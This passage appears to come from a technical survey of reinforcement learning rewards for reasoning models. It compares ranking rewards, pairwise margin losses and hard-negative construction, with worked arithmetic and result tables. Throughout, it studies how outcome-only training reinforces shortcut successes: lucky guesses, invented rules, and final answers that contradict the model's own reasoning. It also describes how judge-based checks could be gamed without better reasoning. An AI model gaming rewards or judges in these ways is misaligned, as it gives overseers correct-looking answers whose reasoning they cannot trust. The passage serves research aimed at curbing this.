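A correct response ranked alone in last place has a raw score of 0 and a reward of 0.5, so its advantage is negative only when more than half the group is correct. On harder questions, training still reinforces every correct response. If only two of eight responses are correct and one is a lucky guess, ranking the guess second lowers its advantage from +1.73 to +0.50. A guess that is the only correct response keeps its full advantage of +2.65.

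Ties also raise the shortcuts' scores, because each tie counts as half a win. If five of the six correct responses were shortcuts, each shortcut would have a raw score of 0.4, above the threshold of 0.25, and training would reinforce them all. In a large group with two tiers, the ranking makes shortcuts less likely only if the ratio of sound to wrong responses exceeds 2p. FAPO's default penalty requires a ratio above 1, so it discourages shortcuts in every such group where the ranking does, and in some where the ranking doesn't.

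### Answers that contradict their reasoning

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on ViRL, a set of questions about images. They compared ordinary RLVR with three versions that add a term to the correctness reward. The first adds the average verdict of a process reward model that labels each step true or false. The second adds a score from 0 to 1 that gpt-oss-20b gives each response separately. The third adds the ranking reward, with the same judge. They tested each model on 500 questions from each of three mathematical benchmarks (MathVision, MathVista and WeMath) and two more general ones (MMMU and MMMU-Pro).

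Ordinary accuracy includes responses whose reasoning contradicts the answer, like the earlier one that derives X = −11. Jia and colleagues therefore define reliability-conditioned accuracy (RC-Acc), which excludes such responses:

RC-Acc = accuracy − share of all responses that are correct but inconsistent.

A judge decides whether a response is inconsistent by extracting the conclusion of the reasoning and comparing it with the final answer. It ignores differences such as a missing unit.

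| Training | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | RC-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| RLVR | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| With process reward model | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| With separate scores | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| With ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

Ordinary RLVR made the model more accurate, but the whole gain came from correct answers that contradicted the model's reasoning. Such answers rose from 3.5 to 11.6 per cent of all correct answers. RC-Acc reached about 51 per cent within the first 30 steps and then fell back by step 140. Ding and colleagues looked for a similar deterioration in mathematics, but the share of flawed successes stayed flat.

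The pattern fits the earlier account of guessing. After RLVR, 7.0 per cent of responses to multiple-choice questions were correct but inconsistent, compared with 3.1 per cent for open-ended ones. In the inconsistent multiple-choice responses, the model typically reasoned to one answer and then gave the letter of another, or guessed the nearest option. Overall, about 19 per cent of its responses were inconsistent, and only a third of those were correct, well below its average accuracy. The reward would therefore reinforce this habit mainly on questions where the model had no better way to answer.

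Training on final answers doesn't always have this effect. When Jia and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K, a set of text-only arithmetic problems, accuracy on the five benchmarks rose from 49.1 to 52.0 per cent, while the share of correct but inconsistent responses fell from 1.9 to 1.2 per cent. The two datasets differ in more than their images, so the comparison doesn't show which feature of ViRL causes the problem.

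Ranking correct responses against one another improved RC-Acc by 7.3 points over RLVR, and 5 of those points came from greater consistency. But scoring each response separately removed almost as many contradictions. Ranking's 2.4-point lead over separate scoring is nearly all ordinary accuracy, and comparing responses may not be the reason for it, because the methods also differ in two other ways. A wrong answer with plausible reasoning can earn a reward of 0.8 under separate scoring but earns nothing under ranking, and only the ranking prompt includes the reference answer.

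The lead is also no larger than the difference between two runs of ordinary RLVR. In the comparison with GSM8K, RLVR on ViRL ended with an RC-Acc of 49.9 per cent, 2.5 points higher than in the main experiment.

Jia and colleagues also argue that rankings are more stable. They had the judge assess the same responses to 500 questions four times. The average variance of the rewards was 0.026 with separate scores and 0.016 with rankings. However, a wrong response always gets a ranking reward of zero, which lowers the average variance if wrong responses are included. If they were included and made up half the sample, the variance among correct responses would be about 0.032, higher than with separate scores.

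### What a judge's measurement can confirm

As with FAPO, the judge that measures the improvement may not be independent of the rewards. Jia and colleagues don't name the judge, so it may even be the same model that supplied the rewards. Its task is different, though, because it checks whether a conclusion matches an answer. Polished writing is less likely to sway that check than a judgment of an argument's quality.

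Because this task is narrow, it misses most kinds of shortcut. Of the three shortcuts in the divisor example, only the response that counts 20 divisors and boxes 24 contradicts itself. The lucky guess and the invented rule both conclude that the answer is 24. RC-Acc for the group would therefore be 62.5 per cent, although only 37.5 per cent of the responses are grounded. The fall from 6.2 to 1.2 per cent is good evidence that the model contradicted itself less, but not that it guessed less or made fewer invalid steps.

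Jia and colleagues read some of the judge's verdicts and found recurring errors. Some questions show the options' content only in the image, which a text-only judge can't see. If a model's reasoning settles on a pictured shape and the model answers "B", the judge may flag a contradiction. It may also flag one when a model mentions a provisional answer and later corrects it in a few words. A model could therefore raise its RC-Acc by naming the letter earlier or correcting itself less, with no improvement in its reasoning. The judge that ranks responses can't see the image either. If a response misreads the picture but reasons consistently from that mistake, both judges may accept it.

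Blind reading by people is a better check. In *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2026) introduced ROAR, a training method that gives correct responses a bonus for resembling the other responses in their group, so it needs no judge. They had a person and a language model assess the same responses to 100 problems that all the models in their comparison had solved, and hid which model had written each response. The human annotator found unresolved errors or inadequate support in 32 responses from a model trained with ordinary GRPO and 18 from a model trained with ROAR. GPT-6.1 Sol, using the same guidelines, found such problems in 42 and 35 respectively.

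The judge also rated ROAR better, but by only half the margin. The two assessors gave the same label to 79 per cent of responses across all the models. The training used no judge, so the model could not learn what a judge accepts. A model trained on a judge's rankings can learn this, so the judge's errors could just as easily exaggerate its improvement.

### A random order does almost as well

A ranking can also improve training for reasons unrelated to the quality of reasoning. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, wanted to train on groups in which every response is correct or every response is wrong, since such groups produce no update in ordinary GRPO. Late in training, fewer than 40 per cent of their groups contained both correct and wrong responses.

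Their method, RLRR, ranks the whole group. Correct responses come before wrong ones, and shorter correct responses come before longer ones, in bands of 2,048 tokens. A trained ranker decides the order within each band. If r is a response's rank and r_max the lowest rank in the group, the reward is

R = correctness reward + 0.1 × tanh(r_max/r − 1).

The adjustment is at most 0.1, so it changes little in a mixed group. In the group of eight, ranking the grounded successes first would give the six correct responses advantages ranging from +0.63 to +0.48. Niu and colleagues also set a floor of −0.001 on the advantage of any correct response, so training penalises correct responses only negligibly, if at all.

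RLRR is poorly suited to finding shortcuts. A correct 1,500-token guess outranks a correct 3,000-token derivation, however the ranker orders them. The ranker learned mainly from an existing reward model's scores, and Niu and colleagues didn't measure whether the reasoning became sounder. Their most useful experiment for judging other ranking methods is a control in which correct responses still outrank wrong ones but the order within each group is random.

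| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Minerva | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.2 | 23.6 | 27.0 | 66.2 | 36.3 |
| Random order within each class | 29.9 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 68.0 | 37.5 |
| Trained ranker | 30.8 | 24.5 | 27.6 | 69.1 | 38.0 |

Ranking the correct responses in random order still produced 1.2 of the 1.7 points gained. Niu and colleagues attribute those 1.2 points to the rule that correct responses outrank wrong ones, and the remaining 0.5 to the ranker.

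If the control kept the limit on advantages, that limit suggests a more specific explanation. When every answer in a group is correct, a random order gives about half the responses positive advantages, and the limit removes nearly all of the negative ones. On average, training then reinforces correct answers on questions the model already solves. A similar limit for wrong responses means that training discourages wrong answers on questions the model never solves. Ordinary GRPO does not have these effects, which require no judgement of quality.

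The remaining half a point may be chance. When Son and colleagues trained the same base model with three different random seeds, ROAR beat GRPO by 6.0 points with one seed and 0.1 with another, and trailed it by 0.9 with the third. Their scores are noisier because they generated one answer per test question, while Niu and colleagues averaged scores over 4 to 32 answers. Even so, a 0.5-point difference between single runs is weak evidence that the ranker contributed anything.

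Results for other group sizes are inconclusive. RLRR's lead over GRPO was 0.4 points with four responses per question, 1.0 with eight and zero with sixteen. Larger groups more often contain both right and wrong answers, which would explain why the lead vanished at sixteen, but not why it was smaller at four than at eight.

The control doesn't directly undermine the Groupwise Ranking Reward. Jia and colleagues don't limit negative advantages, so a random order would push correct responses up and down equally and cancel out on average. There is also no obvious reason why a random order would make reasoning agree with answers, so the gain in consistency is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. But they didn't run a random-order control, which is the only way to measure how much of the accuracy gain depends on the judge's order. They tried four ways of converting tiers to scores, which gave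 RC-Acc values between 53.2 and 54.7 per cent, so the exact conversion seems to matter little.

### When every response is sound

A ranking always has a last place, even if all the responses are equally good. Suppose all eight responses to the divisor question are sound derivations and the judge has to put each in its own tier. Their rewards run from 1.5 down to 0.5 around a mean of 1, so half of them get negative advantages. The last gets −1.53, nearly as large a penalty as the −1.73 that a wrong answer gets in the original group. As with FAPO, a smaller λ wouldn't help when all the answers are correct.

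Ties solve this problem if the judge uses them. When the judge puts all the correct responses in the same tier, each gets a raw score of 1/2 and a ranking reward of zero. A group of eight sound derivations then produces no update, as in ordinary training.

The effect of ranking depends heavily on how readily the judge declares a tie. Jia and colleagues instruct it to tie responses with similar reasoning, so it might still rank one valid method above another. They don't report how often gpt-oss-20b put all the responses in one tier. A single mistake can also penalise a sound response heavily. If the judge ties seven sound derivations and wrongly places an eighth below them, the eighth gets −2.65, the same as when FAPO's judge wrongly flags one response in a sound group.

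Forced rankings do less harm if the judge orders equal responses at random. Yu proves, for a similar comparison-based method, that errors concentrated among nearly equal outcomes don't change the direction of the average update. The same holds for a bias towards whichever response the judge reads first, provided the presentation order doesn't depend on the responses. A consistent bias towards long or tidy derivations does more harm, because when all the responses are sound, the ranking may reflect only length or tidiness.

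ROAR uses no judge but has the same difficulty, because it scores responses by how closely they resemble one another in wording and meaning, and two responses will rarely get the same score. In a group where every answer is correct, the most unusual response gets a negative advantage even if it is the best. ROAR is cheaper and faster than using a judge, though. A run took a little over 11 hours, compared with almost 22 hours and $43 in fees when gpt-5-mini scored the responses in each group.

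A correct response's similarity to other correct responses is only a weak sign that its reasoning is sound. For each of 126 problems, Son and colleagues compared the correct response most similar to the other correct ones with the least similar one. Annotators, who didn't know which was which, found unresolved errors or inadequate support in 22 per cent of the most similar responses and 35 per cent of the least similar, so nearly two thirds of the least similar were acceptable.

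One of these problems asks for the price of barley in a small country that opens to free trade when the world price is $1 a bushel. At that price, people want three bushels and local farmers supply one, so the country imports two. Both responses gave the correct price, but the more typical one repeatedly described the imports as exports. The other described them correctly but received the lower agreement score, 0.671 compared with 0.788.

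## Pairwise margin losses on correct responses

Training can also use a ranking of correct responses in a separate loss instead of in the reward. The loss compares the probabilities that the model gives to two of its own responses, and it reaches zero once the better response is ahead by a set amount, called the margin. PRISM trains process reward models on pairs in a similar way, but it compares a judge's scores for steps rather than the model's probabilities for whole responses.

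### One pair, step by step

The score of a response y is usually its average log-probability per token:

s(y) = (1/|y|) × Σ log π(y_t | question, earlier tokens),

where |y| is the number of tokens and π is the probability the model gives to each one. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means a more probable response. With a margin m, the hinge loss is

L = max(0, m − s(preferred) + s(other)),

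and its smooth counterpart, the logistic loss, is

L = log(1 + exp(m − s(preferred) + s(other))).

Training moves each score against its gradient. While the hinge loss is above zero, its gradient is −1 for the preferred response's score and +1 for the other's, so the update raises one and lowers the other with equal strength. Once the loss reaches zero, both gradients are zero. For the logistic loss, the gradients are −g and +g, where

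g = σ(m − s(preferred) + s(other))

and σ is the logistic function. The push weakens as the preferred response pulls ahead, but never quite stops.

This example pairs a grounded success with a shortcut from the group of eight responses to the divisor question, using invented scores of −0.60 and −0.40 respectively. At these scores, the model gives the grounded success's tokens a typical probability of 55 per cent and the shortcut's tokens 67 per cent. With a margin of 0.10, the hinge loss is 0.10 + 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.30. The first row of the table shows this pair, and the other rows show how training might change it.

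| Grounded | Shortcut | Gap | Hinge loss | Hinge push | Logistic loss | Logistic push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| −0.45 | −0.55 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −0.30 | −0.70 | +0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| −0.90 | −1.00 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The hinge loss acts at full strength until the derivation leads by 0.10. The logistic push barely changes over the same range, because differences between per-token averages are small. Developers therefore often multiply the expression inside the exponential by a constant β. With β = 10, the logistic push starts at 95 per cent of its maximum, then falls to 50 per cent when the gap equals the margin and to 5 per cent when it exceeds the margin by 0.30.

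### Adding the loss to ordinary training

The simplest combined objective is the GRPO loss plus w times the average pair loss, where w is a weight the developer chooses. In the group of eight, three grounded successes and three shortcuts make nine pairs. The loss excludes pairs of equally good responses because neither response is preferred.

The two losses push the shortcuts' scores in opposite directions. GRPO gives each shortcut an advantage of +0.58. In the original version, which averages over each response's tokens and then over the group, the update raises a shortcut's score with a strength of 0.58/8, or about 0.07. Each shortcut appears in three of the nine pairs, so if all nine fall short of the margin, the hinge loss lowers its score with a strength of w/3. In that case, training makes the shortcuts less likely only if w is above about 0.22. With w = 0.1, training still reinforces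 them, at roughly half the strength of GRPO alone.

When every answer in a group is correct, GRPO's rewards produce no update, but the pair loss still produces one because it depends on the model's probabilities rather than on differences in reward. A group of five derivations and three shortcuts has fifteen pairs, and the update lowers each shortcut's score with strength w/3 and raises each derivation's with strength w/5. Lowering w therefore weakens the push on the shortcuts, whereas lowering FAPO's λ would have no effect in such a group.

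The hinge loss also limits the effect of a single misjudged pair. If the judge wrongly prefers the shortcut, the update stops once the shortcut leads by the margin. The same limit applies to a correctly judged pair, where the loss stops penalising the shortcut once the preferred response leads by the margin. The shortcut can therefore end at −0.55, which is still fairly probable.

Averaging over tokens matters because responses differ so much in length. If the derivation has 400 tokens and the shortcut has 40, their total log-probabilities would be −240 and −16, and no realistic amount of training would make the derivation the more probable text. Averaging makes a fixed margin attainable, but it weights each of the shortcut's tokens ten times as heavily as each of the derivation's, as in the original GRPO. Meeting the margin also doesn't guarantee that the model will derive more often than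 it guesses. With average scores of −0.45 for the derivation and −0.55 for the shortcut, the totals are −180 and −22, so that exact derivation remains far rarer than that exact shortcut. The model can word a derivation in many more ways, though, so it might still derive more often overall.

### How both responses can become less likely

The main weakness of these losses is that they depend only on the gap between the derivation and the shortcut, so they can decrease even when the derivation becomes less probable. In the last row of the first table, the derivation falls from −0.60 to −0.90 and the shortcut from −0.40 to −1.00, and the hinge loss is zero.

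Equal and opposite pushes might seem to rule this out. They would if the model could adjust the two scores independently, but both depend on the same parameters. Let u be the gradient of the preferred response's score with respect to those parameters, and v the gradient of the other's. A small step of size η on the hinge loss changes

the preferred score by η(|u|² − u·v),

the other score by η(u·v − |v|²),

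and the gap by η|u − v|², which is never negative.

The preferred response becomes less likely whenever u·v is greater than |u|². For example, if |u|² = 1, |v|² = 4 and u·v = 1.5, the preferred response's score falls by 0.5η and the other's by 2.5η, so the gap grows by 2η. This happens only when the two responses have a lot in common, as two correct answers to the same question usually do, and the step affects the worse one more strongly.

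The pair loss can lower the probability of correct responses, and GRPO's own update counteracts this only when the group also contains wrong answers. The pair loss is most useful in groups where every response is correct, so a developer can add an imitation term there to directly raise the probability of the best response.

Another common approach is to measure progress from a fixed reference model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method of training on pairs, applies a logistic loss to the change in the gap since training began:

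L = log(1 + exp(−β(gap − reference gap))).

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that this makes the reference model's own gap the target margin, which can be negative. In the example, it would be −0.20. With β = 1, narrowing the gap to −0.05 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.62, although the shortcut is still the more probable response. Raising the gap further still lowers the loss, but the gradient weakens as the gap rises, and Yang and colleagues argue that training can get stuck with the shortcut still more probable. They add a constraint that keeps the effective margin from going below zero. The problem matters for shortcuts because a model gives high probability to habits it has already learned, so many pairs will start with a negative gap.

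The reference model also doesn't prevent both responses from becoming less likely. Yang and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which DPO often left even the preferred responses with a probability close to zero.

### A constraint from 2023

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*, encountered the problem while fine-tuning LLaMA models on worked solutions. They sampled eight responses to each of 1,000 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and used ChatGPT to score each response out of 10, deducting a point for every wrong step. They ranked correct and incorrect answers together by score, so a correct answer with a faulty step could rank below a flawless one.

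Their basic loss puts all the pairs inside one logarithm:

L = log(1 + Σ exp(s(worse) − s(better))).

For a single pair, this is the logistic loss with a margin of zero. They observed that the lower-ranked responses were still reasonable text, since a capable model had written them, and that pushing their scores down without limit damaged the model. They therefore added a second term for each pair, which grows when the worse response falls too far. With only one pair, the loss becomes

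L = log(1 + exp(s(worse) − s(better)) + exp(s(better) − s(worse) − 2b)),

where b sets the boundary. The first exponential pushes the worse response down and the second pushes it up. They balance when the worse response is exactly b below the better one. In a longer ranking, the boundary lies b below the lowest-scoring of all the responses that rank higher.

For three of the four models, b was 0.15. In the running example, the shortcut at −0.40 would get a downward push of about 0.22. If the derivation stayed at −0.60, the push would vanish when the shortcut reached −0.75. Below that, the loss would push the shortcut back up, whereas an ordinary hinge loss would have no effect past its margin.

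The table gives results for LLaMA-7B. The third column shows how often the model scored a correct response above an incorrect one. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability, so a higher value means the model assigns lower probability to correct responses. RRHF and PRO are earlier methods. RRHF uses a hinge loss without a margin, and PRO pushes responses apart more strongly when they differ more in quality. All the methods also include an imitation term.

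| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K | Correct scored above incorrect | Perplexity of correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20.8% | 68.7% | 1.60 |
| RRHF | 7.5% | 87.4% | 1.80 |
| PRO | 18.7% | 86.6% | 2.34 |
| Basic loss | 7.0% | 88.9% | 7.81 |
| RRHF, constrained | 25.5% | 79.9% | 1.35 |
| PRO, constrained | 25.8% | 80.3% | 1.45 |
| Basic loss with boundary | 26.1% | 81.4% | 1.37 |

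Without a constraint, each loss made the model much better at ordering responses and worse at solving problems. With the basic loss, the clearest case, the ordering improved by 20 points while the average log-probability of correct responses fell from about −0.5 to about −2.1.

A fall in the probability of correct responses can't be the whole explanation, though. RRHF raised their perplexity only slightly but cut the model's accuracy by almost two thirds, while PRO raised perplexity more and cut accuracy far less. The probability taken from the lower-ranked responses must move to other text, possibly text unlike any response in the group. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the model trained without the boundary repeats meaningless strings of numbers.

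Reducing the weight to a tenth of its usual value improved RRHF's accuracy to 18.8 per cent, still below imitation alone. The constrained versions of RRHF and PRO block the gradient through the worse response's score, so the update raises the better response's score and never directly lowers the other. Applied to the basic loss, this worked nearly as well as the boundary, giving 25.7 per cent compared with 26.1. It is attractive for correct responses because a sound derivation that the judge ranks too low would receive no direct penalty.

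The best of these losses did only slightly better than imitating good responses. Averaged over the four models, the version with the boundary scored 29.9 per cent, compared with 29.0 per cent for a method that added selected responses to the imitation data without ranking them in the loss.

### Which responses newer methods compare

Several recent methods bring comparisons of this kind into reinforcement learning, but they decide which response is better in different ways.

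ConSPO, introduced in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026), compares each correct response with all the incorrect ones in its group. It uses the average log-probability as the score. With a single incorrect response, its loss is proportional to

log(1 + exp((m − s(correct) + s(incorrect))/τ)),

where τ is a temperature that plays the opposite role to β. The lower a correct response scores relative to the incorrect ones, the stronger its upward push, and the incorrect responses with the highest scores get the strongest downward push. It never compares two correct responses, and it discards groups in which every answer is correct.

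The margin in ConSPO grows from zero to 0.01 over the first 30 per cent of training, so that the loss requires only the right order at first and a clearer separation later. On seven mathematics tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 44.4 with ConSPO and 40.0 with GRPO. Without the margin, ConSPO still averaged 44.1. At the temperature of 10 used in training, the margin changes the exponent by only 0.001, which can alter the gradient for a response by no more than about 0.1 per cent. The 0.3-point difference is therefore probably noise, and the margin does not explain ConSPO's advantage over GRPO.

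*AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) builds its pairs from the rewards instead. Two responses form a pair if their rewards differ by more than a threshold, and the one with the higher reward is preferred. It then adds a DPO-style logistic loss on these pairs, computed from average log-probabilities, to the ordinary GRPO loss. The training program raises the weight on the pair loss when that loss contributes too little to the total and lowers it when it contributes too much.

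Yari and Koto reward the format and the model's stated confidence as well as correctness, so both responses in a pair can be correct. With a reward of only 1 or 0, every pair would consist of a correct response and a wrong one. A correct answer earns 2 points, the right format up to 0.9, and well-calibrated confidence up to 1. The confidence reward is 1 − (a − q)², where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence.

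Two correct responses can therefore form a pair, but the soundness of their reasoning doesn't affect which one is preferred. Suppose a lucky guess has a stated confidence of 1 and a careful derivation has a stated confidence of 0.5. With correct formatting, the guess earns 3.90 and the derivation earns 3.65. If the threshold is below 0.25, the loss treats the guess as the preferred response.

Yari and Koto trained three models on GSM8K. With all three, AMIR-GRPO scored higher than GRPO on six other mathematics tests and about the same on GSM8K itself. Some of the gains come from very few answers. On AIME 2025, the smallest model got 5 of 240 responses right with AMIR-GRPO (2.1 per cent) and 2 with GRPO (0.8 per cent). The best value of β also varied between models and tests. The smallest model did best with a gentle setting, which fits the earlier evidence that a strong ranking loss easily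 does harm.

Of these methods, only LACL-GUI is designed to compare successes with one another. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Beyond Success and Failure* for agents that operate computer programs by clicking and typing. Successful attempts at one task can differ greatly in length, because an agent may click in the wrong place, go back and try again. LACL-GUI favours the shorter success. Among failures, it penalises an attempt less if it matched a successful one for longer before going wrong.

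It doesn't use an explicit loss for each pair. It starts from an earlier method, REAL, which treats the rewards as labels for a classifier, and shifts the score of each success according to its length:

shifted score = score + 0.03 × (number of steps − average number of steps).

REAL pushes hardest on successes with low scores, so a longer success, whose score the shift has raised, gets a weaker push. Suppose two successes start with equal scores, but one takes 8 steps and the other 20. Their shifts are −0.18 and +0.18, and the shorter one gets a push about 43 per cent stronger. Both pushes are upwards, so LACL-GUI never makes a success less likely merely because a better one exists. It also drops groups in which every attempt succeeded, even if the attempts differ in length.

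On 222 tasks from OSWorld, a test of computer use, Gu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 50.0 per cent of the time, compared with 47.3 per cent for REAL and 47.2 per cent for GRPO. Its successful attempts were also shorter, averaging 8.2 steps to REAL's 9.1 on tasks where the two models had the same outcome. But the lead over REAL is only about six tasks, and Gu and colleagues trained on the same 222 tasks and chose the best version of the model by its test results. They also introduced preferences among successes and preferences among failures at the same time, so the preferences among successes may not have contributed to the gain.

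Length is a reasonable measure of quality when every extra click costs time. On the divisor question, it would favour the lucky guess.

### Questions the model always gets right

The closest test of a ranking loss on correct responses comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on pairs of correct responses to questions that it had answered correctly eight times out of eight. They ranked the responses in three ways. Two used a judge to compare each pair, either the stronger Qwen3-30B or the model itself. The third ranked responses by average entropy, putting first those in which the model had been least uncertain about each token. A random order served as a control.

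They tried two losses. The first, DPO, used only the best and worst response to each question. The second, a version of RRHF, compared all the pairs with a hinge loss at zero margin, gave more weight to pairs with a larger difference in quality, and added a term for imitating the top-ranked response. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test after training on 2,302 such questions. The untrained model scored 67.8 per cent, and imitation without ranking gave 68.1.

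| Source of the ranking | DPO | Hinge loss with imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 75.5% | 70.3% |
| Lowest entropy | 71.2% | 70.5% |
| Random | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| The model itself | 69.3% | 55.4% |

A random order produced most of the improvement for RLRR but none here, while a good judge's order raised the score by almost 8 points with DPO. This is direct evidence that a model can learn from comparisons between correct responses. A bad order lowered the score substantially with the hinge loss, which fits every pair and not just the extremes. The model's own rankings tended to contradict those of Qwen3-30B, with an average rank correlation of −0.20, and training on them lowered the score by 12 points.

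It is less clear what the base model learned from the good judge's rankings, but it may mostly have learned to write like an instruction-tuned model. The prompts for a related arithmetic task specify clarity, efficiency and proper notation as well as accurate and complete reasoning. When Hiss and colleagues repeated the DPO experiment with the instruction-tuned version of the same model, Qwen3-30B's ranking raised accuracy only from 84.3 to 84.4 per cent.

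On that arithmetic task, made up of long sums such as 381 − 706 − 602 + 383, the lowest-entropy ranking did best. With the hinge loss and imitation, it raised accuracy from 10.6 to 29.3 per cent, compared with 19.4 per cent for imitation without a ranking. The hinge loss may have contributed little. A response in which the model was rarely uncertain usually has a high average log-probability too, so most pairs would already be in the required order, and a hinge loss with no margin is zero for such pairs. The gain more likely came from imitating the most confident response.

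Hiss and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on hard sums, using the model's own ranking:

| Version | Accuracy | At least one of eight answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.6% | 51.5% |
| Full method | 39.8% | 77.5% |
| Equal weight for all pairs | 39.6% | 77.0% |
| Pushing pairs apart even when in order | 36.6% | 74.0% |
| No imitation of the best response | 6.7% | 28.0% |

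Without imitation, the ranking loss left the model worse than before training. Adding it to imitation of the top-ranked response raised accuracy by only 1.1 points at the best weight, 0.01, and weights of 0.5 or more lowered accuracy. Removing the hinge, so that training kept widening gaps between responses that were already in the right order, lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

Ranking also added about a point to imitation in the 2023 experiments. But the ablation has little bearing on pairs of correct responses, because it used hard questions, which Hiss and colleagues defined as those the model answered correctly in at most two of eight attempts. Each question could therefore supply at most one pair in which both answers were correct. They didn't repeat the ablation on questions the model always solved, and they noted that a better judge might make the ranking loss more useful.

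None of these papers reports results for a margin loss that is applied during reinforcement learning to correct responses ranked by how well their reasoning supports the answer. Wang and colleagues use the closest measure, ranking responses by wrong steps, but they mix those pairs with comparisons between right and wrong answers. Hiss and colleagues compare only correct responses, but rank them by general quality. A fair trial would need two controls, one that imitates the top-ranked response without a pair loss and one that ranks the correct responses in random order.

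## Finding or making hard negatives

A pair loss on correct responses needs at least one grounded success and one shortcut success for the same question. The shortcut success is the hard negative, because it closely resembles a good response but training should make it less likely. If a group contains no shortcut success, the developer can make one. This can also make labelling easier, because the developer knows how the response was produced.

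### Why shortcut successes are useful and often missing

When training compares the derivation of 24 divisors with a response that answers 20, the model can learn to distinguish them by their answers alone. If the second response instead reaches 24 by the invented rule, only the reasoning differs.

An identical opening focuses the comparison even more. If two 200-token responses share their first 150 tokens, a pair loss raises and lowers the probability of each shared token equally. These effects cancel, so the update acts only on the last 50 tokens. Independently sampled responses rarely share such a long opening, though, and when their wording is merely similar, the update can make both responses less likely.

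*F-GRPO* treats a group as N independent samples, which makes it possible to work out how often a useful pair appears. If each response has probability g of being a grounded success and q of being a shortcut success, the chance that the group contains both is

1 − (1 − g)^N − (1 − q)^N + (1 − g − q)^N.

| Question | Grounded | Shortcut | Both among 8 responses | Both among 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
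| Medium | 35% | 15% | 70% | nearly 100% |
| Hard | 10% | 5% | 18% | 96% |
| Nearly solved | 93% | 2% | 15% | 73% |

In the first row, half the answers are correct and 30 per cent of those are flawed, in line with the shares Ding and colleagues measured. Ordinary sampling produces plenty of pairs in this case, but far fewer on hard or nearly solved questions. Larger groups help, but generating 64 responses takes about eight times as much computing as generating eight. Negatives also become scarcer as a method reduces shortcuts.

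### Selecting, eliciting and constructing negatives

Developers can select negatives from the responses the model writes during ordinary training, as FAPO and the ranking methods do. These negatives are responses the model actually produces, but a judge has to identify them and will mislabel some.

Researchers can also elicit negatives by changing the model's input, for example by adding the answer or hiding evidence. They can then label the response based on the change they made. This is the reverse of removing a hint to see whether the model still gives the same answer.

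Finally, researchers can make a negative by editing an existing response. They then know exactly where the flaw is, but the edited text may be one the model would never write.

### HIPPO: comparing responses with rationalisations

Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, elicit negatives to deal with questions a model has already seen. DeepScaleR, a popular set of mathematics questions for reinforcement learning, includes American competition problems going back to 1984. Many models were probably trained on these earlier and may recall the answers. Lin and colleagues consider it impractical to keep such questions out of earlier training, because developers want good reasoning data at that stage too.

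Their method, Hint-Injected Pairwise Policy Optimization (HIPPO), works as follows:

1. The model answers each question eight times in the usual way, reasoning first and answering afterwards.
2. It writes eight more responses with the correct answer already filled in at the start, so the reasoning can only justify that answer.
3. A judge with 4 billion parameters compares each correct ordinary response with all eight hinted ones, in both orders.
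4. An ordinary response that wins more than half of its comparisons gets a pairwise reward of 1. Otherwise it gets 0.

The total reward is

R = correctness + format + 0.25 × pairwise reward.

The hinted responses are used only for comparison and never enter the update. Suppose all eight responses in the group for the divisor question are correctly formatted, the three grounded successes pass and the three shortcuts fail. The grounded successes then get an advantage of +0.81, the shortcuts +0.31 and the wrong answers −1.69. Training makes a failing correct response less likely only if the passing responses outnumber the wrong ones by more than four to one. FAPO has the same threshold when λ is 0.4. Judging this group takes 96 comparisons, because each of the six correct responses is compared with eight hinted ones in both orders.

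Lin and colleagues derive the method from the aim of keeping the model's distribution of responses, π, away from that of a model that relies on memorised answers, π_C. The usual measure of the difference, the KL divergence, has no upper limit and becomes very noisy for long responses. They therefore work with a lower bound:

D_KL(π ‖ π_C) ≥ 2(w − 1/2)²,

where w is the average rate at which ordinary responses beat those of the memorising model. The bound comes from Pinsker's inequality, which states that the KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. That distance is the largest gap in average score that any rule scoring responses between 0 and 1 can produce between two distributions. The win rate against the memorising model is one such rule, and that model's own responses must average 1/2 under it if the judge treats both sides alike. A win rate of 0.8 therefore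 guarantees a divergence of at least 0.18.

The bound shows only that the two distributions differ. A model can differ from a memorising one without reasoning soundly, so the preference for better reasoning has to come from the judge. The derivation is also for the raw win rate, whereas HIPPO uses a pass mark.

To make sure the model knew the answers, Lin and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bare answers to about 5,000 questions, with written reasoning for a fifth of the data. They then applied reinforcement learning to the same questions. They trained one model this way on mathematics questions from DeepScaleR and another on medical exam questions from MedQA. The table shows average accuracy over five tests for the mathematics model and six for the medical model.

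| Training | Mathematics model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| Then ordinary RLVR | 54.0 | 53.0 |
| Then scoring each response separately | 52.8 | 47.8 |
| Then comparing ordinary responses with one another | 53.4 | 49.9 |
| Then comparing them with a worked solution in view | 52.5 | 52.4 |
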